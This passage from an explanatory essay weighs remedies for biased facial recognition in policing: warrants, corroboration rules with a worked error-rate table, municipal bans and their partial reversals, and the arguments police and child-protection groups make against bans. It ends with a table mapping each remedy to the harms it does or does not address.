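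A warrant makes an officer justify a search to someone outside the police, which should deter searches made out of curiosity or spite. It is less effective at preventing officers from selecting suspects by race, because a judge reviewing a well-founded request to search for one suspect cannot tell whom the officer chose to ignore. Requiring a warrant for street scans would restrict police much more, because an officer could rarely get one while someone waited on the pavement.

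Some rules require police to corroborate a match. Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit led to a rule that the city's police must find other evidence before they put a person identified by facial recognition in a line-up. The other evidence must come first because a line-up that follows a search is not independent evidence.

Suppose police investigate 100 matches, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A witness at a line-up might pick out 80 per cent of the culprits but also 40 per cent of the innocent lookalikes. An independent check, such as whether the person's phone was near the crime, might fit 90 per cent of the culprits and 5 per cent of the innocent people:

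| Evidence after the match | Culprits it supports arresting | Innocent people it supports arresting | Share of arrests that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Independent check | 54 | 2 | 96% |

Comparing a suspect with the footage can help police avoid arresting the wrong person. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 over a stolen phone although, according to Communications of the ACM, he did not resemble the person in the video.

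Requiring corroborating evidence before an arrest can prevent most wrongful arrests even if error rates still differ between groups, which makes it one of the most useful remedies for false matches. But the group with more false matches will still face more investigations, and an officer who scans someone because of his race has wronged him before anyone looks for corroborating evidence. The rule also works only if police follow it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests excluding evidence from court when they don't, and publishing how many searches led to arrests and how many were mistaken.

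### Banning whole systems

In August 2018 Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, called for a total ban on facial recognition. Stark summarises their reasons as follows: people cannot easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold databases of named photographs, cameras are cheap and widespread, and faces are central to identity and social life. All four reasons would apply even if the software worked equally well for everybody. But they mainly concern privacy and freedom, so a person could accept them and still deny that the technology discriminates.

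Stark wants a near-total ban on facial recognition because he thinks turning faces into numbers is discriminatory in itself. He would control the few remaining uses as strictly as plutonium. Aids for people with impaired sight, for example, might need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, as some medical devices do. These controls would be harder to enforce than those on plutonium, which is hard to make and can be weighed by inspectors, because anyone can copy a face matching program onto a phone.

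American cities have tried narrower bans. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, and Boston did the same in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Such a ban would have stopped Rite Aid from using the technology in its Portland shops, which debiasing could not have done.

San Francisco soon found that its ban was too broad. It covered city employees' iPhones, which unlocked by recognising faces, so the city amended the law in December 2019 to allow such devices. Legislators had banned them by accident because they had defined the technology rather than the harmful use.

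Some governments have reversed their bans at least in part:

- **Vermont** banned police use in 2020 but made an exception the next year for investigating the sexual exploitation of children.
- **New Orleans** banned it in December 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to use it to investigate violent crimes.
- **Virginia** largely stopped local police from using it in 2021. A year later it allowed a list of uses, provided that the software found at least 98 per cent of true matches in a NIST test and its performance varied little between demographic groups.

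Virginia's law is some of the best evidence for the objection that debiasing helps facial recognition spread, because legislators lifted a ban on the condition that the software's accuracy differed little between groups. The law does not show that they would have kept the ban if no software had met that condition.

City bans also have limited reach. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run searches for them. A city cannot stop federal immigration agents from scanning its residents. Members of Congress have proposed suspending government use of facial recognition nationwide until Congress authorises it, which would cover both other police forces and federal agents.

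### The case against bans

Police and child-protection groups argue that a ban would prevent too much useful work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in the first five years they used it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, has used a tool called Spotlight to identify child victims of sex trafficking. In 2023 the charity worked with the FBI on an operation that identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers. Aid workers have also used facial recognition to identify refugee children separated from their families.

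Child-protection cases are the hardest for supporters of a ban to answer. A search that starts with a photograph of a missing child gives officers little chance to choose people by race, and a false match probably does less harm if someone checks it before acting. The use of facial recognition to find trafficked children is hard to reconcile with the view of Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher, who told Communications of the ACM that "nothing good" could come of the technology and that even improving it could make society worse off. But these cases mostly support an exception to a ban, like Vermont's.

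The figures for ordinary policing are harder to interpret. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before. Without figures from a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Some of those arrested would presumably have been caught anyway, though perhaps later and after committing more crimes.

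At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police stopped the other 79 without arresting them. Many people would think those stops were justified to protect a crowd. The operation shows how much police would lose under a ban, and also how much power they have over people whom the software identifies correctly.

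Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, takes a position between the two sides. He believes that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory" and that it still needs legal safeguards and oversight, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This suggests that he doesn't think equal error rates are enough.

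### Remedies and harms

A police force could combine several remedies, for example by testing its software, limiting searches to serious crimes and publishing whom it scans. None of them works well against a government that intends to discriminate, because that government also writes the rules and appoints the regulator. In the table, "enforced categories" means using a label to exclude people or make them conform, even when the label is correct by the operator's definition.

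| Remedy | Unequal error | Wrongful labelling | Enforced categories | Unequal selection | Discriminatory purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | Reduces it | Reduces it where appearance can settle the label | No effect, or makes enforcement more effective | No effect | No effect, or helps the operator |
| Withdrawing a label | Ends it for that label, but not in face matching | Ends it in that product | Ends it in that product, but staff can still exclude people | No effect | Little effect while other products offer the label |
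| Banning some inferences | Ends it for the listed traits | Ends it for the listed traits; the EU omits gender | Same as for wrongful labelling | Little effect | Some effect, unless police are exempt |
| Serious-crime limits and warrants | Fewer errors, but the ratio between groups may remain | No effect | No effect | Some effect, mostly on minor offences | Some effect if judges are independent |
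| Corroboration | Fewer wrongful arrests, but the ratio may remain | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Oversight of who is scanned | Can reveal it if forces log mistakes | Only if the regulator covers classification | Only if the regulator covers classification | Can reveal it and stop it | Can expose it if the regulator is independent |
| Banning a system | Ends it for the users the ban covers | Ends it if the ban covers classification | Ends enforcement by machine, but not by people | Ends unequal scanning, but not unequal stops | Removes one tool, if the government obeys the ban |
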